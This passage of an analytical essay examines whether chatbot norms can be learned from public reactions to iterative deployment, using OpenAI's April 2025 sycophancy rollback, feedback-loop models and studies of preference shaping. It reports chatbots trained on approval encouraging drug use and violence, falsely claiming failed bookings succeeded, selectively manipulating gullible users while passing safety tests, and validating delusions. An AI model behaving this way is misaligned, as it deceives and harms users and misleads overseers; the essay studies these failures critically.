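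Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, notes how first-personal this kind of experiment is. Mill lived through the trial for years and had to make sense of his own experience. People in an A/B test may not know they are in one, and no one asks them to make sense of their experience. Mill and Anderson therefore support learning from long experience much more than learning from clicks.

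The economist Friedrich Hayek offered a different account of how norms arise without a designer. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, from the 1970s, he argued that certain rules spread because the groups that happened to follow them prospered, although the people who obeyed them often could not say what purpose they served. This supports the first premise, because it suggests that no committee could have written down good rules beforehand. It supports the fifth premise less, because a rule that spreads by making a group successful need not be one that its members would endorse, and so need not be a considered norm. A chatbot's manner could likewise spread across the industry because it keeps customers.

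### Whether the norms are missing

People had norms against flattering someone into a bad decision long before chatbots existed. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update, but OpenAI had no test for it. Much of what looks like an absence of norms may be a failure to apply existing ones.

The first premise is more plausible where familiar norms conflict. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every night about her failing marriage. A friend may take her side, a counselor should question her account and keep a professional distance, and an advice book can't detect that she reads it every night. The chatbot resembles all three in some respects, and people who agree about friends, counselors and books can still disagree about whether the chatbot should urge her to talk to someone else.

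OpenAI also limits the scope of the argument. In 2023 it wanted society to agree on very wide bounds for the use of AI and to leave individual users a lot of discretion within them. Altman treated some of those bounds as already known when he told the interviewer Tucker Carlson that helping people build bioweapons is not in society's interest (Fortune, 2025). Society has little to learn from public reaction about that rule, but more to learn about matters such as how often an assistant should disagree with its user or how readily it should offer comfort.

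### What use reveals, and what reactions add

The best evidence for the second premise comes from OpenAI's account of what it learned in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. It concluded that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its evaluations miss. OpenAI acknowledged a more serious problem, that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, only after the Raine lawsuit.

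OpenAI might have learned some of this before release. It already had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's mood or opinions back to them, but it had not made their work part of its launch reviews. Testers could also have held conversations lasting many hours. It is harder to learn in a laboratory how many people would turn to a chatbot for comfort, because that depends on what the public chooses to do.

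In both cases, people's use of the system revealed facts about behavior, but those facts don't settle what the norm should be. Once OpenAI knew that people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice, it still had to decide how ChatGPT should advise them. The facts help because considered values depend on relevant information. But a developer could collect them by studying conversations and injuries, without letting anyone's approval or anger decide the norm.

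The second and third premises are also in tension. If people cannot judge a behavior well until they have lived with it, a rating given seconds after a response comes too early to be very useful. A defender of the argument can accept this and give more weight to reactions from people with longer experience, but must then give up some of the speed that makes iterative deployment attractive. A developer who releases a new version every few weeks rarely learns how people judge the last one after living with it.

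The third premise is almost certainly true if it means only that reactions carry some information about what people would endorse on reflection. A reaction carries such information if it is even slightly more likely when people would endorse a behavior on reflection than when they would not. Suppose that half of all new versions are ones users would endorse on reflection, and that users approve of 90% of those and 80% of the rest. Approval then raises the probability that users would endorse a version from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. A developer would be unwise to release anything on that basis. If widespread complaints follow 40% of the versions people would reject and 10% of those they would endorse, complaints raise the probability that people would reject a version from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.

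These figures are invented, and no one knows the real ones. To estimate them, a developer would need an independent measure of what people endorse on reflection, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. In April 2025, users' approval in A/B tests conflicted with the complaints after launch, and the third premise gives no basis for deciding which to believe.

Defenders could make the more modest claim that public reactions alert the developer to possible problems. Someone then examines the conversations and decides whether anything is wrong. OpenAI came close to this position when it wrote that user feedback is critical but that interpreting it correctly is the company's responsibility. This version fits the evidence better, but it gives the company much of the work of discovering norms, which the original argument credited to society.

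### Mistakes that a rollback cannot undo

The fourth premise is well supported for changes of tone. OpenAI reversed the April 2025 update within days. If the only fault had been excessive cheerfulness, users would have been irritated for a few days and the company would have learned something useful.

Rolling back an update does not undo what people did on its advice. Suppose a faulty update leads one user in a million to take a serious and irreversible step, such as giving up a vital medicine. In a trial with 100,000 users, the expected number of cases is 0.1, and there is about a 90% chance that none occur. Among 500 million users, the expected number is 500. This invented example supports the second premise, since the harm becomes visible only when a great many people use the system. It also counts against the fourth premise, because by then hundreds of people have suffered harm that no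 later version can reverse.

Altman accepts some harm of this kind. According to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, he told Politico in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He said he would not trade those benefits for a guarantee of no scams, misuse or major hacks, because he expects people to do far more good than harm. He made an exception for "really catastrophic risk", including a serious loss of control to AI. The dispute over the fourth premise is therefore partly about which harms are tolerable, and a few people can lose everything even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms overall.

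A month earlier he had compared AI with aviation, an industry that learns from each accident. Financial Express' *‘Trust us’* reports that he soon clarified that he was not equating the Hugging Face attack with a plane crash, and said that learning quickly from small accidents might prevent large ones. In aviation, however, an aircraft must pass testing and be certified by regulators before it carries passengers. Investigators who do not work for the manufacturer examine crashes, so the public does not have to take the manufacturer's word for what went wrong.

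Some releases cannot be reversed. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behavior), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. Withholding a system does not always contain it either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to contain them, a claim the company disputes.

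OpenAI's incomplete rollback in April 2025 and its delay in retiring GPT-4o suggest that the Collingridge dilemma applies to chatbots, even though a company can change software overnight. It can be hard to change a chatbot quickly once people have built routines around it and developers have bundled its faults with its strengths.

### When repeated corrections converge

A simple model shows what the fifth premise requires. Let x be the warmth of a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 10, and let x\* be the warmth that people would endorse on reflection. Reactions point towards x\* + b, where b is their bias. With each release, the developer moves a fraction k of the way from the current warmth to the level that reactions favor:

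new x = x + k(x\* + b − x)

Each release multiplies the distance from x\* + b by 1 − k. The table shows a chatbot that starts at 9 when people would endorse 5.

| Size of correction (k) | Bias (b) | Warmth of successive versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 9, 7, 6, 5.5 | Settles at 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9, 8, 7.5, 7.25 | Settles at 7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 9, 3, 6, 4.5 | Swings, then settles at 5 |
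| 2 | 0 | 9, 1, 9, 1 | Never settles |

With a bias of 2, the chatbot becomes stable and complaints die down, but it stays two points warmer than people would endorse. A developer could easily mistake this for success. More rounds of the same feedback do not help, because repetition removes random error but not bias.

Overcorrection makes the behavior swing back and forth even when reactions are unbiased, and delay makes this worse. Let k be the size of each correction relative to the error people reacted to. Swings begin when k exceeds 1 if the developer responds to reactions to the current version, but when k exceeds only 0.25 if it responds to reactions to the previous one. A company that is slow to learn how people react should therefore make smaller changes, although public anger tends to push it towards large ones.

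Behavior can also swing because different people complain each time. Suppose half of users would endorse a warmth of 3 and half a warmth of 7, and only dissatisfied users write in. When the company sets warmth at 7, it hears from people who want 3, so it moves to 3 and hears from the others. This cycle can continue indefinitely without anyone's values changing. The company could stop it by surveying a random sample of users, which would show the division, or by letting each user choose a level.

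OpenAI's later changes, first towards less flattery, then more warmth, then less moralizing, fit more than one of these patterns. They could be a swing between extremes, or steady progress on separate traits, since a chatbot can be warm without praising a bad plan. Distinguishing the two would require measuring each trait across the releases and comparing it with what users would endorse, and a record of complaints doesn't measure either the traits or what users would endorse.

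The model assumes that x\* is fixed, which it may not be if chatbots change the preferences by which people judge them. It also leaves out a process on which Mill, Popper and Hayek all relied, in which people learn by comparing the different ways of doing things that other people or groups try side by side. When a company gives hundreds of millions of users the same default personality, they have little to compare it with. Competing chatbots and adjustable personalities restore some of the variety.

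### Experimenting on the public without its consent

Users accept a chatbot's terms of service, but they seldom know when the developer changes its behavior. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle, so it did not announce it. Critics object that developers are experimenting on people who never agreed to take part. In a well-known precedent, researchers altered the emotional content of the posts that Facebook showed to nearly 700,000 users for a week in January 2012, to see whether the users' own posts would change. They did not tell the users, and the published results caused an outcry in 2014. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) discuss the ethical problems of such research in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*.

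The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) argues that if Steve Jobs had been launching a revolutionary cancer drug instead of the iPhone, society would have insisted on a decade of trials. One could defend faster release on the grounds that most software does less harm than a bad drug, but that defense is weaker for a product that people consult about suicide or medication.

The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed that social experiments with technology should require informed consent, as medical experiments do. Van de Poel finds this unworkable. Developers often cannot identify everyone a technology will affect, and even if they could, each person could veto something that might greatly benefit everyone else. The information needed for informed consent may also not exist yet when a technology is new. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group representing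 people with similar interests and risks could consent on their behalf, but van de Poel doubts that a majority vote in such a group would still amount to informed consent.

He recommends starting instead from four broader principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and treating people justly. For chatbots, respecting autonomy might mean announcing changes and letting users decline them, while justice might mean keeping teenagers and people in crisis out of early trials. OpenAI took a step in this direction after April 2025, when it said it planned to let volunteers try some versions before launch. The volunteers have consented, but their families, who may have to live with the consequences, have not. Volunteers are also likely to be enthusiasts, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how a new version will affect someone lonely or unwell.

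Altman's remark about accepting bad things drew a similar objection. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) collects critics' responses, including the pollster Adam Carlson's complaint that Altman had not said which bad things he meant. People who haven't been told what the risks are cannot agree to accept them.

Defenders reply that developing AI behind closed doors would be worse than releasing it, because a few insiders would decide how it behaves and who may use it. The public would not have consented to that any more than to an experiment. Altman said in July 2026 that he was "terrified" of a world in which people use real fears about AI to reserve it for a small group. According to Mediafax's *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI*, he said in the Politico interview that it was completely unacceptable for one company to control access to the most advanced systems and set the terms on which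 society benefits.

The argument counts against secrecy, but releasing a system does not by itself take decisions about AI behavior away from insiders. Altman told Carlson, the interviewer, that philosophers and ethicists inform the Model Spec and that he and the board ultimately decide what goes into it. He said he wanted it to reflect a weighted average of humanity's moral view, but whoever sets the weights has considerable power. The public can react to a released system, but the company chooses which reactions to measure and how to respond.

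A company can also avoid both closed development and unannounced experiments by announcing changes, beginning with volunteers and letting outsiders examine the results. A regulator could require all of this. *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, notes that no institution has formally tested the proposal to treat new technologies as social experiments under continuous monitoring.

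## Discovering a norm and creating one

In the model of a chatbot's warmth, the level people would endorse stays fixed while the developer searches for it. Suppose instead that people get used to the chatbot they have. It starts at a warmth of 9 when its users would endorse 5. With each release, the developer moves the chatbot halfway towards the users' level, while the users' level moves a quarter of the way towards the chatbot's. After one release the chatbot is at 7 and users would endorse 6, and eventually the two levels meet at about 6.3. If the chatbot had started at 1, they would have met at about 3.7, and complaints would stop in either case.

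Preference shaping is a system's influence on the preferences by which people later judge it. When a system has helped shape those preferences, people's approval is weaker evidence that it behaved well. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases in which long interaction builds a system's own objectives into its users' preferences. The system then appears to serve wishes it helped create. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides some evidence of preference shaping, reporting that exposure can induce demand for future AI companionship.

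### How preferences change

People sometimes change their preferences by learning what they like. The economics paper *Preference Discovery* takes up Charles Plott's 1996 suggestion that people may not know their tastes until they have tried things. Someone who dreads blunt criticism might try a blunt chatbot and find that it improves her work. Her approval is good evidence because it depends on what the chatbot is like. If the criticism had been useless, she would probably still dislike it.

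Habituation makes a thing more agreeable through repetition, whatever its merits. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example based on the cooking game Overcooked. A player comes to enjoy whichever task she has just done, and a robot assistant acts to maximize her enjoyment. Each dish takes three deliveries of onions but only one of a plate, so a player who likes delivering onions gets more enjoyment from each dish. The robot therefore blocks the plates until she prefers onions. Her new preference is real, but she would have come to prefer plates if the robot had blocked the onions instead.

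People also adapt their preferences to limited options. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In the chapter of the same name, Elster asks why a society should choose between options by people's preferences if people adjust those preferences to the options they have. By his own preferences, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, but he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster adds that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would end up satisfying them.

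*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) distinguishes the fox in the fable of the sour grapes from a person who follows the Stoics' advice and gives up a hopeless wish in order to be happier. That person changes what she wants, but the fox also adopts a belief about the grapes without evidence. In Elster's cases, the dislike tends to vanish once the object comes within reach.

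Adaptation can also keep people from complaining. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They did not consider themselves malnourished or feel angry about their situation until a government program informed them about it. They then began to protest. Users who have known only flattering assistants might also have no complaints, so a developer should not take their silence for approval.

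Manipulation changes what people believe, want or do by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) group manipulative chatbot outputs by whether they distort what users believe, keep them using the system longer or bring them back to it, or steer their decisions. A companion chatbot could do all of this while also teaching its user something true about what she needs, so her approval of it can have several causes.

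### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that scores what happens. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what people want and never changes.

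Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written θ, which cover anything that affects a person's evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. A person can therefore evaluate the same event differently after her cognitive state changes. Sometimes one policy is best under every reward function she could come to have. If no policy is, the researchers call the problem normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to choose which of the person's reward functions to use.

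Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Each day an AI system can show him some, which makes him a believer by the next day, or leave him alone, which returns him to his ordinary views. With his ordinary views, Bob scores a day without conspiracy content at 10 and a day with it at −100. As a believer, he scores a day without it at −100 and a day with it at 100. The table shows the totals over three days if Bob starts with his ordinary views.

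| Whose scores count | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracies daily |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is on each day | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

The system should leave him alone if we judge by his initial preferences, but make him a believer if we judge by his current or final ones. Over n days, showing him conspiracies daily scores 100n − 200 by his current preferences and leaving him alone scores 10n, so influencing him scores higher from the third day. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences. A system that maximizes current satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the changed person's long-run average score is higher than any the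 unchanged person could reach.

### Eight standards and where they fail

Following Bob's initial preferences gives the answer most people would want, but following initial preferences works less well in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life. In another, a reader enjoys clickbait today and then loses faith in all her recommendations. In a third, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but after exercising she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired.

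Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what the system should maximize or respect:

| Standard | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Current preferences at each moment | Makes Bob a believer |
| Final preferences | Makes Bob a believer, even over a single day |
| Initial preferences | Makes Derek a miserable poet, and keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one |
| Preferences people would have had without the system | Makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
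| Current preferences, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Permits only inaction in most examples |
| Current preferences, one step at a time | Serves clickbait |
| One set of preferences that the designer singles out as correct | Requires someone to choose the set, and still makes Derek a poet if the choice is his ambition |
| Every self the person could become must find the outcome at least as good as inaction | Never nudges Diana, and often permits nothing |

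Several feedback signals each resemble one of these standards. Carroll and colleagues liken clicks to current preferences, because people click based on their preferences at that moment. They liken training on human ratings to final preferences, because people rate a response after it has affected them. Training a model to follow the developer's behavior specification comes closest to singling out one set of preferences.

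Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. To tell the cases apart, someone has to look at how the new preference came about and what it is a preference for.

According to Carroll and colleagues, the argument that making Bob a believer is right because he would be so much more satisfied assumes that the scores of different selves share a common scale. If ordinary Bob could enlarge his objection to outweigh the believer's future pleasure, the believer could enlarge his pleasure in return, and neither would have reason to stop. The model is limited by its assumption that the designer knows everyone's reward functions and by its need for a baseline of doing nothing, which is hard to define for a chatbot that people already use every day.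 The examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. The model also has no direct way to represent what a person thinks about how her own preferences change.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a chatbot directly on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers trained the chatbot on conversations with especially high or low ratings, ran the new version with more simulated users, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

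Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In conversations modeled on therapy, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, because those users rated encouragement highly. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot falsely reported success, since users could not see the error. It left out the dangers when users asked whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

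In a further test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background notes implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while everyone else's implied independence. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behavior in the 2% and advised the rest appropriately, even when the notes did not call anyone gullible. This version scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

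The remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to stop the behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. But in the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped inventing bookings and began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

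This was an early result with simulated users. The researchers' prompts determined what those users would reward, so the experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. It is also better evidence of manipulation than of preference shaping, because in most settings the chatbot exploited wishes or ignorance that users already had. The chatbot's advice changed how users later rated it only in the setting about trying something harmful, where it led them to act and enjoy the result. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

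Later work with real users has found cruder faults. The repeated goodbyes that Han and colleagues observed at Meta were a nuisance rather than a way of exploiting vulnerable users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving chatbots in live use, concludes that models that predict thumbs-up clicks or continued conversation are unsuitable as direct training targets. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the prediction model scored long answers higher than questions. As with hearts, clicks tended to come at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The developers used these predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses.

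The evidence for targeted manipulation still comes largely from simulations. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of models that compete for audiences, also used simulated users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, but that there is limited evidence on how far AI's manipulative abilities will grow.

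### Why shaping alone does not discredit a preference

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that people acquire all their norms through practice, so discounting preferences that a practice helped to form would mean discounting every preference. Mill, for example, came to value poetry by reading it, and nobody thinks less of his judgement for that.

A preference can deserve weight even if it has a bad origin. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practice tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game, and losing it would harm her. Her love of tennis is a reason to let her play, but it does not show that her parents were right to force her. Similarly, a company whose chatbot has made users fond of praise may owe them some consideration before removing it, but their fondness does not prove that the praise was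 right.

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker offers a more technical defense in *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*. He considers sequences of changes in which people favor each step by the preferences they have at the time. If no such sequence can return to its starting point, an economist can still rank outcomes consistently even as preferences change. Otherwise, people might approve every step and end up where they began, and the word "improvement" would mean little. But even under his condition, users could approve each of twenty slightly more flattering versions of an AI and arrive at one that they would have found repellent at the start.

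### Testing how a preference formed

Asking people again once they know what shaped a preference also tests whether it formed acceptably. As Breakey reports it, the philosopher Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that whether an adapted preference is rational depends on whether the person would endorse it after examining it. Amy's preference passes this test, but that of the customer with the invented booking fails because her satisfaction depended on not knowing what had happened.

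This test catches deception well, but Bob the believer would pass it because he knows what made him believe and approves of it. People can also recognize an influence and still give in to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users who noticed flattery stopped talking to chatbots except for practical tasks. One of them warned others, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

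It also helps to ask people beforehand. Elster made an exception for people who deliberately reshape their own desires. While rested, Diana could authorize the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, and a user could ask a chatbot to wean her off reassurance. Bob gave no such permission. But requiring prior consent for every change would rule out much learning. Mill, for example, could not have known what poetry would do for him before he read it.

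Another test is to restore the missing option and see whether the preference survives. The fox would want the grapes again if someone lowered them. Time away from a system can also test a preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a randomized study before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater wellbeing. A developer could ask volunteers to use a plainer chatbot for a month and then choose between it and the original, although some might choose the plainer one only because they had got used to it.

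To separate learning from habituation, a developer could randomly assign new users to a warm or a plain version, let both groups try both versions after some weeks, and ask them to choose. If the groups converge on one version, experience has probably taught them something about it, though both may share a weakness for flattery. If each group prefers the version it started with, exposure is producing the preference, as it did when the imaginary chatbots settled at 6.3 and 3.7. A lasting split isn't always a problem, since any familiar custom may do for something like a chatbot's greeting. But if the behavior affects people's health or how they treat others, the developer needs a reason for its choice other than the approval of people already used to it.

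## Immediate approval and later judgement

A user can approve of a chatbot's reply and later withdraw that approval, even if the chatbot hasn't changed her preferences. When she clicks thumbs-up, she usually hasn't yet sent the message it drafted, bought the product it recommended or shown her plan to anyone else. She rates the reply on how it reads and on the results she expects, and the reply itself has influenced those expectations. A developer who trains on such ratings therefore rewards replies that raise users' expectations, whether or not the results meet them.

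### An impulsive self and a patient self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host. When a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, the host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping someone would take it away. Their model describes a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy but fails because it infers what they want from what they do.

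Each user in the model has a "system 1", which reacts on impulse, and a "system 2", which thinks ahead. The model treats system 2's preferences as what the user actually wants. She goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine how the visit goes:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value of what she could have done with the time instead.
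- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. On average it wants 1/(1 − q) items.
- p is the probability that an item tempts system 1, in which case she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness, after the British word for food that makes people want more.

While system 2 is still interested, she gains v − W from each item. Once it has had enough, she gains nothing more, but she leaves only when an item fails to tempt her. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. The expected value and length of a visit are therefore:

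value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected value is negative.

For a chatbot, let each reply be an item and let flattery raise p, with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8. Suppose the user clicks thumbs-up on impulse whenever a reply tempts her, and a week later can say accurately what the visit was worth to her.

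| Version | Thumbs-up rate | Replies per visit | Value of the visit, judged a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| Flattering | 60% | 6.5 | 1 |
| Very flattering | 70% | 7.33 | 0.17 |

The very flattering version scores highest on both immediate measures and lowest on the later one. If the developer adds a little more flattery and p reaches 75%, the value of a visit falls to −0.5 and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, visits are longest when their value to the user has fallen to zero, so the developer would see engagement rise steadily until users suddenly left.

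Longer visits can be a good sign. Suppose that whatever makes replies more tempting also makes them better, as humor might in a language tutor, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens a visit from 5 replies to 6 and raises its value from 2.5 to 3.5. Raising p further to 0.8 lengthens the visit to 9 replies but lowers its value to 1.7. A developer who knows only the length of visits cannot tell whether the next increase in p will help users or harm them.

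The model makes the moral assumption that system 2 is right about what is good for the user. A tired person who enjoys an extra half hour of chat may have no reason to defer to the part of her that wanted to stop. The model also assumes that system 2 can predict what a visit will be worth. A user who doesn't realize that a chatbot's praise is unearned cannot make that prediction, so she may keep returning long after the model predicts she would quit.

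### Ratings of real conversations

The best evidence from actual use comes from Claude, the chatbot of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient measure of agreement because the scale has only four levels.

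They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could lead the user to believe something false. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that a government or a criminal network was stalking them.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, for instance by letting it decide whether her partner is "toxic" and whether she must leave.
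- Action distortion potential means that she hands over actions that ought to express her values, such as writing to someone she loves. Some users asked for each message word for word and came back for the next one.

The study measured potential because a transcript seldom reveals what a user values. People can hand a decision to someone else and be glad they did, as patients often are with doctors.

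Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

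Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subject areas.

In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. Summaries of these conversations include remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

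Among the rated conversations, the thumbs-up rate was well below average for those with signs of distorted action and for those in which users had made value judgements that were not their own. The researchers did not detect the second harm at all in the December sample. But the rate was above average for conversations in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. Some of these users had also acted, by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most of them kept their beliefs. Acting on a chatbot's output seems to lower a user's rating only if the user comes to see the action as a mistake.

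Even the drop in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier identified distorted actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who has just told a chatbot that she regrets what it led her to do is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The low and high ratings also came largely from different conversations, and the researchers did not follow individuals over time, so they could not observe anyone approving of a reply and later rejecting it.

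The ratings have other limits. Each covered an entire conversation, so a user might have approved of the first nine replies but not the troubling tenth. Users who chose to give feedback may differ from the many who never do. No one knows whether the same people would have rated a more careful reply even higher. Still, the study shows that a developer who relied on thumbs-up clicks would get little warning of these patterns and might be encouraged to strengthen them.

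Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, of the kind developers use in training, favors disempowering replies as the raters did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the average reply, so the model did not favor disempowering replies as strongly as the raw clicks would suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

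### Experiments with flattering advice

Sharma and colleagues could only observe people who had chosen their own conversations. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, assigned people at random to flattering or critical advice. They first measured how much 11 widely used models flatter. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that the writer of each post had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

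Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI. In the third, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The researchers had tuned the flattering chatbot to endorse users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

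Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the average rating after flattering advice minus the average after critical advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
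| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats and the experiment on tone, they also trusted the flattering system 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

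A machine-like tone did not weaken the effect on people's judgement, and neither did knowing that an AI had written the reply. If that holds for commercial chatbots, a developer cannot fix the problem by making its system less gushing, since a cool reply that takes the user's side has the same effect. Cheng and colleagues found a likelier cause, which is that flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and considered that person's point of view less. A user who rates the advice on the spot is therefore missing the point of view of the person she quarreled with, which she will learn when they next meet.

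However, Cheng and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the advice again after such a meeting. They found that the replies people preferred made them less willing to make amends, but not that people later rejected those replies. In the live chats, the researchers could not know who had really been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They compared endorsement with disapproval, so criticism may account for part of the differences.

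### Moving the moment of judgement

If people rate too early, a developer can ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. Each shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must choose among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate feedback, for which a language model playing the shopper compared two conversations as soon as they ended. They trained another on what they call hindsight feedback, for which the simulated shopper compared the conversations only after making a choice and learning something about how it had turned out.

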